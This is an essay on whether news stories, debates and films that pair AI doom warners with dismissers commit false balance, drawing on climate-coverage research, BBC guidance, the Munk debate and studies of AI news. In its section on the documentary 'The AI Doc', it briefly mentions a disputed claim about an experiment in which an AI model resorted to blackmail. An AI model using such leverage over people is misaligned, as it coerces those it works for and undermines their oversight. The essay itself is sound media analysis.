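# Whether pairing AI doom warners with dismissers is false balance

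## What is false balance, and how was it shown in climate coverage?

False balance in news coverage means giving positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is clearly unequal, so that audiences misjudge how much support each position has. Critics accused climate coverage of this for years. Some now say the same about coverage of artificial intelligence, where a news story, debate or film may pair a warner with a dismisser. Here, a warner is someone quoted for the view that advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and a dismisser is someone quoted for the view that this risk is negligible, unfounded or not worth attention now.

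Pairing two opposing guests does not by itself show whether the coverage misinforms anyone. Guests given equal airtime may each represent half of a profession, or one may represent nearly all of it. Researchers studying climate coverage had a way to tell which was the case. Their work and the objections to it show how much a critic must establish to support a charge of false balance.

### The balance norm

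False balance grows out of an ordinary professional habit that media scholars call the balance norm. The media scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1989 that balance requires reporters to "present the views of legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides in any significant dispute" and to give both sides "roughly equal attention". *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of the problem in climate news, used this wording as its definition of balance. The definition doesn't include criteria for deciding which spokespersons are legitimate or which disputes are significant.

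Reporters rely on balance because they can seldom check a technical claim themselves. In a 1992 article that Boykoff and Boykoff quote, Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". In their account, a reporter usually lacks both the hours and the specialist knowledge to test what a scientist tells her, even if she has trained in science writing. So she finds someone who disputes the claim, quotes both, and leaves the reader to judge. This takes only one more phone call and protects her from being accused of taking sides. Dunwoody later proposed a remedy, weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter also tells readers where most evidence and expert opinion lie.

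The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whose work the 2004 study also draws on, argued that giving equal weight to each side's best arguments is a basic check on biased reporting when the issue is political or social. He saw a problem when reporters apply the same rule to a scientific question and present competing views as though they had equal scientific standing. Unlike a voter's preference on taxation, a claim about what is heating the atmosphere needs scientific evidence.

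Boykoff and Boykoff (2007), in *Climate change and journalistic norms*, described how two other newsroom habits, the taste for personal stories and the taste for drama, combine with balance to produce stories of duelling scientists. Each scientist gets about half the attention, and the audience cannot see that one represents thousands of researchers who publish in peer-reviewed journals and the other a few dozen who mostly do not. In a footnote to their 2004 paper, Boykoff and Boykoff also observed that equal time favours the speaker whose view is easier to digest, because a new and complex idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one.

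### What Boykoff and Boykoff counted

Maxwell Boykoff, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Jules Boykoff, then at American University, set out to test Gelbspan's complaint by counting news stories. They searched databases for the phrase "global warming" in the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The search ran from 1988, the year the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that humans were warming the planet, to 2002. They excluded editorials, columns, letters and book reviews because opinion pieces aren't expected to be balanced. That left 3,543 articles, which they sorted by date and sampled at regular intervals from a random starting point to get 636.

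They then coded the articles on two questions. The first concerned the human contribution to warming. They sorted the 340 relevant articles into four categories by how each treated the claim that human activity was warming the planet in a way distinct from natural variation.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles | Articles (worked out from the shares) |
|---|---|---|
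| Balanced: roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% | 179 |
| Mainly affirming: both sides present, emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% | 120 |
| Mainly sceptical: both sides present, emphasis on doubt about it | 6.18% | 21 |
| Affirming only: no opposing view | 5.88% | 20 |

The balanced articles would not have seemed odd to readers at the time. In one of them, a Los Angeles Times reporter wrote in 1992 that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was dangerously overheating the planet, while sceptics saw no evidence of warming beyond the climate's natural swings. In another, a Washington Post reporter in 1995 paired the fears of the president of the Maldives, whose islands rising seas could submerge, with a prediction by the forecaster Piers Corbyn. Corbyn said that by 2000 people would probably regard the man-made greenhouse theory as the century's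 biggest scientific gaffe.

The 179 balanced articles would have been accurate if scientists had been evenly split, so showing bias required a measure of scientific opinion that didn't come from the newspapers. "Balance as Bias" took that measure mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body, founded in 1988, that has scientists review climate research for governments. The paper defined bias as the gap between the coverage and that benchmark, and took no position on whether the newspapers leaned left or right. It then compared, year by year, the proportion of balanced accounts in the press with the proportion in the scientific discourse. In 1988 and 1989 the difference was not statistically significant, because most articles in those years stressed the human contribution to warming. The difference was significant in every year from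 1990 to 2002.

In this scheme, the category judged closest to the science was the second, in which the reporter quoted both sides and made clear which had the better support. Quoting a sceptic therefore did not count against a story unless the sceptic's view was given weight out of proportion to its support.

Coverage turned towards balance even as the IPCC was growing more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff put this down to politics. Around 1990, a small group of sceptical spokesmen became regular sources, and government officials overtook scientists as the people reporters cited most. People from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups later drafted a plan, leaked to the press in 1998, to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. The planners had noticed that newsrooms committed to covering every side would give space to an opposing view if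 someone supplied it. They set aside $600,000 for media work and proposed to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

The study treats scientific agreement as clear and consistent across the whole period, a weakness in its benchmark that it does not address. In support, it quotes the IPCC's well-known phrase about a "discernible human influence" on the climate, but that phrase comes from the IPCC's second assessment, which the study dates to 1996. A reporter who gave sceptics half a story in 1991 was departing from a weaker consensus than one who did so in 2001. The charge of false balance is therefore strongest for the later years. A fairer test of the earlier articles would compare each one with what the IPCC had published by that date.

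### Science and policy: Fleck's objection

For the study's second question, coders examined 367 articles to see whether each favoured immediate and mandatory measures against warming, favoured cautious and voluntary ones, or gave the range of options roughly equal attention. They classed 78.20% as balanced, 11.17% as leaning towards caution and 10.63% as leaning towards urgency. They believed the scientific community had agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary, so they counted the balanced articles as further evidence of bias, which was more widespread here than on the first question.

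In 2005 the science journalist John Fleck disputed this part of the argument on his blog, Inkstain. He wrote that the IPCC does not hold that warming "must be addressed immediately", as the paper claimed. The panel assembles the best available analysis, and policymakers then weigh costs and benefits and decide what to do and when. Fleck therefore saw an article that quotes people for and against immediate emission cuts as "explaining the debate", not as false balance, because both sides have standing in a political argument.

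Fleck also disputed the paper's opening example, a Washington Post story from December 2002. The paper presented the story in a way that made the Post itself seem to assert "numerous uncertainties" about warming. In the story, Bush administration officials cited the uncertainties at a policy conference to explain why they wanted only voluntary measures for the time being. Fleck conceded that he would have faulted the Post too if it had asserted the uncertainties in its own voice.

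Boykoff and Boykoff had some evidence for an expert view on action. More than 700 scientists reviewed the first IPCC report at a conference in Geneva in 1990, and in their closing declaration they urged countries to act immediately. In 1992 some 160 countries signed the UN climate convention. But the declaration was a recommendation, based on the scientists' own sense of acceptable risk as well as their knowledge of the atmosphere, and the treaty was a bargain between governments. Neither makes it an error to report that other people want to move more slowly. Climate scientists have no special authority over how much present income a country should give up to protect future coastlines.

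The most telling responses came from people on the paper's own side. A teacher who used the article in class replied beneath Fleck's post, defending the findings on the science but conceding that the premise of a consensus on policy was flawed. The teacher added that the Post had let the officials' remarks stand without correction, which is a complaint about accuracy. There was "intense debate" over what should be done, how, and by whom, according to a footnote in the same authors' 2007 article. In 2008, Maxwell Boykoff wrote a commentary in Nature Reports Climate Change about a televised Republican debate whose moderator had asked the candidates whether climate change was a serious threat and caused by human activity. He objected that she had combined two questions. He wrote that there was clear scientific consensus on the human contribution, but that whether the threat was serious was a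 judgement call, open to legitimate debate. Fleck observed on Inkstain, with some satisfaction, that this quietly corrected the mistake of 2004.

So the 78.20% figure should not be used as a measure of false balance. The 52.65% figure still can be, and Fleck himself acknowledged that the analysis of how journalists had characterised the science found significant problems. The distinction also matters well beyond climate coverage. People who disagree about AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much weight a small chance of one deserves, and what governments should do. A body of experts could in principle show that a news story had misreported the likelihood, but it has much less authority to settle the other two questions. The phrase "serious risk", which is central to many of these arguments, combines the likelihood of a catastrophe with the weight that likelihood deserves.

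Fleck also raised a doubt that is harder to answer. Citing the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., he noted that American polls had repeatedly shown wide public acceptance of the greenhouse consensus, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that balanced reporting had kept the public uninformed. The teacher answered with a Fox News poll in which only 59% thought human activity had influenced the climate. Counting articles cannot settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure what readers believe.

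### Later counts

The 2004 result became a standard citation, and people kept using it to describe the press long after the sampled articles were published. But a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff alone had already found that American newspapers still diverged from the consensus in 2003 and 2004, that the divergence declined in 2005 and 2006, and that British papers showed no significant divergence in any of the four years. This summary of the follow-up comes from *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), the large update that Boykoff co-authored.

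They hand-coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people read each article independently. Of the 2,662 articles that conveyed a view of what causes climate change, 2,397 (90%) presented humans as the significant cause, in line with the consensus. Another 150 (5.6%) gave human and natural causes equal standing, and 113 (4.2%) played down or denied the human role. The balanced share was 6.9% at the New York Times and 3.9% at the Washington Post, both of which had been in the 2004 sample. They concluded that it was time to retire blanket statements that balanced coverage of climate change is dominant.

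The fall from 53% to 6% overstates the change somewhat. The later sample includes letters and editorials, which the earlier one left out. The later study also counts articles as accurate if they simply take human-caused warming for granted, such as a report on a senator's plans for an emissions bill. The 2004 coders, who were looking for treatment of the debate over causes, may not have counted such articles at all, so part of the drop may come from including more kinds of articles. The earlier difficulty about policy also remains to some extent. One of the examples of false balance that McAllister and colleagues give is a 2014 story from the Times of London, in which the meteorologist Richard Lindzen told members of parliament that doing nothing for fifty years would be better than current policies for cutting emissions, which is largely an opinion about risk and policy. Even so, differences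 in method are unlikely to explain all of such a large drop. Within the later data, where the method was constant, the fitted share of accurate articles also rose from about 87% to about 92% over the fifteen years.

Accuracy varied by year and by newspaper. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and the press made a scandal of them. It was highest in 2015, at 96%, in the run-up to the Paris Agreement. Canada's National Post, the Daily Telegraph of Sydney with its Sunday edition, and Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday all scored between 70% and 73%, while the Toronto Star reached 97%. In the National Post, 20% of articles downplayed or denied the human role in climate change and only 9% were balanced, and the proportions at the Mail were similar. False balance was therefore the smaller part of the problem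 at these papers, and using the term for all of their inaccurate coverage would misdescribe plain advocacy.

A 2017 study by Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser, as summarised by McAllister and colleagues, found that journalists were moving towards interpretation. They still quoted contrarians, but in a context that dismissed their position. Rachel Wetts, however, reported in 2020 that press releases opposing climate action had received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as releases calling for it. She took this as a sign that false balance persisted. But coverage that favours one side two to one is hardly balanced, though it may be unfair. Fleck's objection also applies to her finding, since the releases were about climate policy.

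### How the BBC changed its rules

Academics count the views in news coverage after it has appeared, but an editor has to decide on the day whom to invite. The BBC struggled with that decision for a long time as it tried to turn the criticism of false balance into a rule.

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review the accuracy and impartiality of its science output. The *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) was complimentary on the whole. Jones mainly worried that programme makers sometimes applied the impartiality guidelines in an "over-rigid" way and gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". He cited coverage of claims about the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and the existence of man-made climate change. The Trust agreed that programme makers should not treat opinion and evidence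 as equals, and told staff to avoid a false balance between well-established fact and opinion. It added that critical opinion still had its place and that experts are sometimes wrong. This caveat mattered because the BBC was scrutinising a few findings too much while accepting most others with little question. A team at Imperial College London, which analysed a sample of output for the review, found that only a minority of science items contained any cautionary comment on the scientific claims.

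The new rule was "due weight". Editors did not have to give a minority view as much space as the prevailing consensus, but leaving out an important perspective could still count as a lapse. In March 2014 Jones complained publicly that BBC News was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford reported in *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (2014). That year a listener also complained that the format of a debate on Today, Radio 4's flagship morning programme, gave an impression of parity between Lord Lawson, a former chancellor and climate sceptic, and an eminent climate scientist. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the BBC accepted that it should have made it clear enough that Lawson held a minority view on the science.

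Lawson appeared on Today again in August 2017 and made false claims about the climate. The regulator, Ofcom, ruled the following April that the programme had broken broadcasting rules by not challenging him sufficiently. Ofcom's complaint was about weak questioning, which can happen with any number of guests, so the episode is not a clear example of false balance, though people often describe it as one. A clearer example came in the summer of 2018, when BBC Radio Cambridgeshire had a sceptic with no research record in climate science debate a scientist from another field on whether humans had caused climate change at all. DeSmog's *Scientists Urged to Take a Stand Against BBC’s False Balance* (2018) recorded the annoyance that followed.

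A few weeks later, in September 2018, the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, offered all editorial staff a training course and pointed them to a four-page briefing. Hickman (2018), in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*, obtained a copy and understood it to be the corporation's first formal guidance on the subject. The briefing, the BBC's *Climate Change*, names the IPCC's position as the best science on the question and tells journalists that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate". It compares this to not inviting a guest to deny that Manchester United won 2-0 on Saturday, because the referee has spoken. Deniers may still appear occasionally, if the interviewer knows enough to challenge them. The briefing also gives sceptics a place in debates on matters such as the speed and intensity of future change and what governments should do. This is close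 to the distinction Fleck drew between the science and the policy thirteen years earlier, now issued as an instruction to journalists.

The BBC's briefing also unintentionally shows that guidance on reporting expert opinion correctly can itself overstate that opinion, in this case in the alarming direction. It told staff that most climate scientists regard two degrees as the point at which warming could become irreversible. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist whom Hickman asked to check the text, did not agree that any such consensus existed.

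The BBC's current rules, set out in the *Impartiality* chapter of its 2025 editorial guidelines, cover every subject. They state that "false equivalence does not achieve impartiality" and that views with less evidence or less support need not have similar prominence. Where there appears to be a consensus, staff should report where it lies and give it due weight, without presenting received wisdom as self-evident fact. No view is excluded on principle. These rules are more guarded than the football comparison, and probably better suited to a field such as AI, where the main questions are not settled.

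### What a verdict of false balance requires

A critic who accuses any other kind of coverage of false balance should be able to meet all four conditions drawn from the climate dispute.

Testing coverage for false balance requires a stated claim. Boykoff and Boykoff's first measure worked because it set the proposition that humans were contributing to warming against the proposition that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Their second measure failed because it tested a preference. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to test. Two guests who seem to contradict each other about it may agree on how likely harm is and differ over regulation.

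The critic also needs a measure of where evidence or expert opinion lies that is independent of the coverage and of the critic's own convictions. Climate researchers had two such measures, and McAllister and colleagues cite both. The IPCC had published a series of assessments, and a set of studies had put agreement among relevant experts on the human contribution to climate change at 97%. The two measures agreed, which is a large part of why the charge of false balance was accepted. The measure has to date from the same period as the coverage, and a newsroom's general impression of what scientists think is not a substitute, as the sentence about two degrees shows.

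Then the coverage has to depart from the measure. The best articles in the 2004 study quoted both sides, so the presence of a dismisser or a warner on a panel is not enough to show false balance. It depends on emphasis, such as who gets the last word and whether the reporter indicates that one guest speaks for a small minority. A single programme can be at fault, but a claim about "the media" needs a sample. Coverage can also depart from the measure in either direction. Two articles in McAllister and colleagues' sample attributed climate change to human activity alone, and the researchers counted both as inaccurate. If experts are widely divided on a claim, giving two guests equal time may represent them fairly.

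The last condition is that the audience must be likely to come away with a wrong idea of the evidence or of how far experts agree. In 2014, a plain statement that Lord Lawson held a minority view might have prevented that, even with both men still in the studio. The climate studies offer the least evidence on this condition. Researchers read the newspapers closely but only inferred their effect on readers, and testing that inference requires experiments on actual readers.

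## Who says AI risk coverage is falsely balanced, and in which direction?

Some critics think journalists and film-makers create false balance by giving AI doom warners too much weight, while others think they give dismissers too much. Critics also complain that any format with only two sides leaves out most of what people believe about AI. Each charge depends on an assumption about what experts think, which the critics seldom support with figures.

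### Too much weight for warners

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, has argued that the media give people who warn of AI doom authority they have not earned. She made this argument in 2026 in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a Techdirt review of the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Daniel Roher, who directed the film with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and he interviews well-known people in AI to find out whether this is a good time to have a child.

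Weiss-Blatt says the film is based on false balance, and her definition of the term assumes that "the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side". Her example is that the film features both Fei-Fei Li, whom she calls a pioneering computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she calls "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, as another critic quoted in her review mentions.

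Weiss-Blatt also criticises the film for putting the most frightening predictions first and ending with a call to action from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, whom it presents as standing between the two camps. She disputes his neutrality, saying his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, for work that included coordinating that movement's message. She also says that Yudkowsky has urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", that the AI executive Connor Leahy has called for a 20-year pause, and that the film should have told viewers how drastic such interviewees' proposals are.

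Part of the review concerns accuracy rather than balance. Weiss-Blatt disputes three claims that Roher let pass, about an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail, how lightly the law regulates AI, and data centres' use of water. Too much deference to warners can't explain why he let the water claim pass, because it came from the journalist Karen Hao, whom Weiss-Blatt lists among the film's voices on AI ethics. Like the BBC's second Lawson interview, these are failures to challenge a guest.

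Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, also by Weiss-Blatt, extends the argument to the press. She writes that reporters who quote warnings of catastrophe rarely mention the two movements behind many of them. Rationalism grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism tries to direct charitable money to where it will do the most good. She adds that reporters seldom name the wealthy donors who have funded hundreds of organisations working on existential risk from AI. She wants journalists to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. She also thinks newsrooms have a commercial reason to favour warners, and cites a Guardian writer who said his paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion article on the best cases.

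The charge assumes that evidence or expert opinion clearly favours the dismissers, but Weiss-Blatt offers no survey or scientific assessment to show this. She quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says that human extinction by software is an extraordinary claim and that its proponents know they lack the evidence. Her definition of false balance requires something close to overwhelming evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe. Even if Silva is right, his argument establishes only a lack of evidence that it will.

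The usual reply is that some of the field's most eminent scientists are warners. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both raised the alarm, shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on machine learning. If Roher had put Bengio in Yudkowsky's place, the mismatch of credentials would disappear, but viewers would hear much the same warning. The contrast with Li is therefore very weak evidence of how much support each position has. Weiss-Blatt also doesn't report what Li says about catastrophe in the film. But the reply defends the warning better than the casting, because Weiss-Blatt's list of the film's participants, which may be incomplete, includes neither Bengio nor Hinton. The three award winners also disagree about the risk, since LeCun is a dismisser.

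Defenders of the film can also point to the range of people in it. By Weiss-Blatt's account, they include critics of the industry such as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, the technology enthusiasts Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bender, a computational linguist, has criticized the warners. In June 2023 the Columbia Journalism Review quoted a tweet in which she compared AI executives' warnings to shouting about a monster to distract people from what their companies were doing.

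Replying to a similar point in the comments under her review, Weiss-Blatt accepted that the film gave the optimists room, but said its last segment was designed to recruit activists. If so, the problem is advocacy more than balance. A film can also interview thirty people and still emphasize one person's opinion. Some of the other reviewers she quotes thought Roher had been too gentle with everybody, including the enthusiasts.

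### Too much weight for dismissers

Shakeel Hashim's *The media reckons with AGI* makes the comparison with climate coverage from the opposite direction. Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter about AI, and wrote the essay for Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025 while he was grants director at Tarbell, which funds journalism on AI. He writes that journalists "peddled both-sidesism" for decades after James Hansen's 1988 testimony, and he fears they are making the same mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He says most journalists scoff at the idea and treat it as a marketing stunt by technology executives, although people inside the companies sincerely intend to build AGI and many expected to do so within two years. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, Filan (2025) interviews him about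 the same gap between what journalists and AI researchers believe.

Hashim's evidence is mostly about whether AI companies are sincere in pursuing AGI and how soon it might arrive. A reporter who calls AGI a mere sales pitch may well be wrong about what the companies are trying to do. But Hashim concedes that the researchers could be mistaken, as others have been before, and their success wouldn't show that a catastrophe must follow. Someone can also agree with him about AGI and still dismiss the danger. He cites LeCun as a long-time sceptic who had come to expect AGI within a decade or two, yet LeCun went on rejecting the idea of an existential threat.

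This also means that Hashim and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, since her complaint is about extinction and his is mainly about AGI. A newspaper might exaggerate the risk of extinction and also dismiss AGI. The scoffing that Hashim describes, which treats AGI only as marketing, leaves one side out instead of balancing the two. That may be worse than giving both sides equal space, but it calls for a different remedy.

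An employee of Tarbell repeated the complaint in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, and linked to articles that treated AGI as hype. A commenter objected that doubting rapid progress in AI is "a perfectly valid opinion" and that journalism can't be accurate if it shuts sceptics out. The employee agreed that sceptical coverage was legitimate and that the talk of marketing hype was "not baseless", but still thought most articles either embraced the companies' claims or rejected everything, and few gave the best arguments on both sides, which amounts to asking for more careful balance.

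Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had taken the comparison with climate further. His *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) built on an earlier paper about scepticism as a political tool. Both papers were about superintelligence, AI significantly more intelligent than people in all major respects. In the earlier one, he distinguished scepticism that aims at better understanding from scepticism that people voice for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. The tobacco industry used the second kind when it promoted the idea that the science on cancer was unresolved.

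Baum gave several reasons why the same strategy might work for AI. Large corporations had money at stake, and there were already many sincere doubters, so a company would not have to invent any. The uncertainty would also be hard to resolve, because nobody could study a superintelligence before one existed. Many of the experts best placed to judge the risk were building the technology. Baum compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop.

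In 2018 he saw hints of this, including academics protecting the reputation of their field and sceptical remarks by the heads of technology companies, but he did not claim that any of it had happened on a large scale. He saw no advertising campaigns, and most of the existing doubt looked to him like honest debate.

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum extended the criticism of journalistic balance to coverage of superintelligence. He suggested directing journalists towards questions with two defensible sides, such as how far governments should regulate AI or what values its makers should build into it. His example of a clear falsehood was a narrow claim by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI. A survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university. On larger questions, such as whether superintelligence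 is possible and when it might arrive, Baum found "rather little consensus" among experts.

Critics who treat dismissers like climate sceptics assume that most qualified people accept the warners' claim, but in 2018 a researcher who took the danger seriously did not think anyone could yet say so. Expert opinion may have changed since then, and a later section examines the surveys.

The reply to the charge is that doubt about an AI catastrophe can arise without anyone manufacturing it. Baum himself traced much of it to the field's history. Grand promises repeatedly failed and funding then collapsed, so older researchers had reason to distrust predictions that machines would surpass humanity. The doubters are not marginal figures, either. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun considered the idea of an existential threat "preposterously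 ridiculous". Her headline oddly sets a poll of business executives against one computer scientist, without indicating what other computer scientists think.

John Mecklin also takes catastrophic risks seriously. He edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which is known for its Doomsday Clock. In 2023 he told the Columbia Journalism Review that scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether the kind of machine superintelligence that might threaten humanity would ever arrive.

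Both camps face suspicion about their motives. LeCun worked for Meta, which had a commercial reason to want the public calm. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies had similar interests, signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics quickly suggested that executives were exaggerating the danger to look powerful and responsible. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* likewise treats talk of superintelligence as intentional political work, and describes governments' attention as clustering around speculative future systems. Critics of the climate sceptics could produce a leaked plan with a budget. Without documents like that, accusing either side of bad faith is mostly guesswork.

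The reply addresses only the suspicion that dismissers are insincere, but a programme can also give too much weight to an honest sceptic.

### Only two sides

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt also objects to framing AI debates as a choice between a future in which AI saves everyone and one in which it kills everyone, which she calls a "false dichotomy". She says the many possibilities in between get less attention because they are less exciting. On this view, even two perfectly chosen guests would misinform an audience, because most views about AI match neither guest's.

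A public debate in Toronto in June 2023 is a good test of the complaint. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Mitchell had debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell one-on-one on a similar motion in the same series in 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

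The Toronto panel's credentials would be hard to improve on. Global Nerdy notes in *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* that each side had a Turing Award winner. The problem is with what the speakers believed. Karl von Wendt (2023) summarised their positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, but he described himself as heavily biased towards the warners, so his version of the opposing case needs some caution.

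| Speaker | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Is there an existential risk? | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes, with a probability above 10% | Nobody can simply assume that such AI will be safe or impossible |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes | Recent systems changed his mind about how far off it was |
| LeCun | Yes, though important elements are missing | About as likely as an asteroid wiping people out | People will not build AI that they cannot keep safe |
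| Mitchell | No | Negligible | AI will stay below human level for a long time, and the worry distracts from present harms |

LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion, but from nearly opposite premises. LeCun expected superhuman machines and trusted engineers to control them, while Mitchell did not expect such machines. On whether such AI is coming, LeCun was closer to Bengio than to Mitchell, his debate partner. A report that two experts supported the motion and two opposed it would have been accurate but would have left out this disagreement.

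The numbers are also easy to confuse. Von Wendt, who had followed the debate closely, first wrote that Bengio put existential risk at 10% to 50%. A commenter writing as Bengio replied under the post that the range referred to the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

The motion was also narrower than the range of worries about AI that Munk Debates described, which included deepfakes, mass propaganda, the concentration of power in a few companies and, last, loss of control. Someone who feared the first three but doubted the last had no obvious way to vote. The motion set no probability threshold either, so someone who put the chance of disaster at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have supported it.

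The audience voted 67% to 33% for the motion beforehand and 64% to 36% afterwards, according to a comment under von Wendt's post that cites the organisers' results. The official page names LeCun and Mitchell the winners on a swing of three points, though Global Nerdy reported four. Neither figure is a good measure of persuasion. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the final voters may not have been the same people who voted before the debate. Munk Debates (2023) nevertheless carried a summary saying that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. Many more people could have changed their minds in both directions and still produced a net shift of three points.

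One defence of two-sided formats is that a debate needs a definite claim, which can be true or false. Without one, the discussion is so vague that nobody can tell whether the speakers disagree. The Toronto format also gave each speaker six minutes to open, followed by rebuttals and about 40 minutes of open discussion, which was enough for an attentive listener to notice how differently LeCun and Mitchell reasoned. Adding more speakers does not guarantee accuracy. *The AI Doc* included warners, ethicists, enthusiasts and executives, and Weiss-Blatt still accused it of false balance.

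Leaving positions out is a fault only when the audience takes the two positions on stage to be the whole range, or mistakes agreement on the vote for agreement on the reasons. The complaint about omitted positions assumes that experts differ on several questions and that their views can't be placed along a single line. If most experts held views close to either Bengio's or LeCun's, two speakers would represent them well enough.

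### What studies of AI news have counted

Studies of AI coverage do not clearly favour any of these critics. Rasmus Nielsen reviewed several of them in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In a 2018 study of the British press, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. Researchers in Canada found that technology news was optimistic and critical voices were scarce. A later review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively, often from an economic angle.

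Most of the research that seems to contradict Weiss-Blatt covers the years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. She cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI, and Nielsen accepts that early work on generative AI comes closer to her description. Coverage may have been positive about AI for a decade and then alarming for some months. Negative headlines may also be about cheating in schools or lost jobs rather than extinction.

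João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's summary of their work, *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or the climate. Magalhães thinks the newspapers should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies are introducing AI. The usual pairing of doom warners with dismissers also leaves these people out, because they don't necessarily expect extinction and certainly don't think the technology is harmless.

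The largest of these counts, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), deals specifically with harms. It covers 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms each article reported and sort them into seven categories, after checking its work against hand-coded samples. GPT-4o identified harms in 12,385 articles. Paywalls and missing pages kept many other articles out, so the sample leans towards free news.

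Of the American articles, 37.3% reported social, economic or environmental harms and 31.1% reported malicious use, with some articles counted under both. The category that includes loss of control, which Allaham and colleagues call AI system safety, failures and limitations, appeared in 20.0%. This category also includes problems such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, so the 20.0% doesn't measure coverage of catastrophe alone. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote more about systems that work badly, while right-leaning ones concentrated on capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction.

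Boykoff and Boykoff compared climate change coverage with a measure of expert opinion. None of these studies does the same for AI risk, and neither Weiss-Blatt nor Hashim cites one that does. Allaham and colleagues recorded which harms an article mentioned, but not who disputed the harm or how much space the dispute received. An article that quoted only Bengio on extinction could therefore have received the same code as one that gave LeCun half the space.

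## Does quoting both sides change what audiences believe?

Experiments can show how a story affects its readers, which counting articles cannot. Researchers give different versions of the story to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, so any difference is probably due to the version they read or to chance.

Critics who call such pairings false balance assume that quoting one expert on each side lowers perceived consensus, meaning how much an audience thinks experts agree. They also assume that lower perceived consensus weakens people's belief in the claim or their willingness to act on it. The experimental evidence is stronger for the change in perceived consensus than for the change in belief.

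### Vaccines and autism

Some of the earliest direct tests used the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of article, which presented claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated topic. People who read the article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

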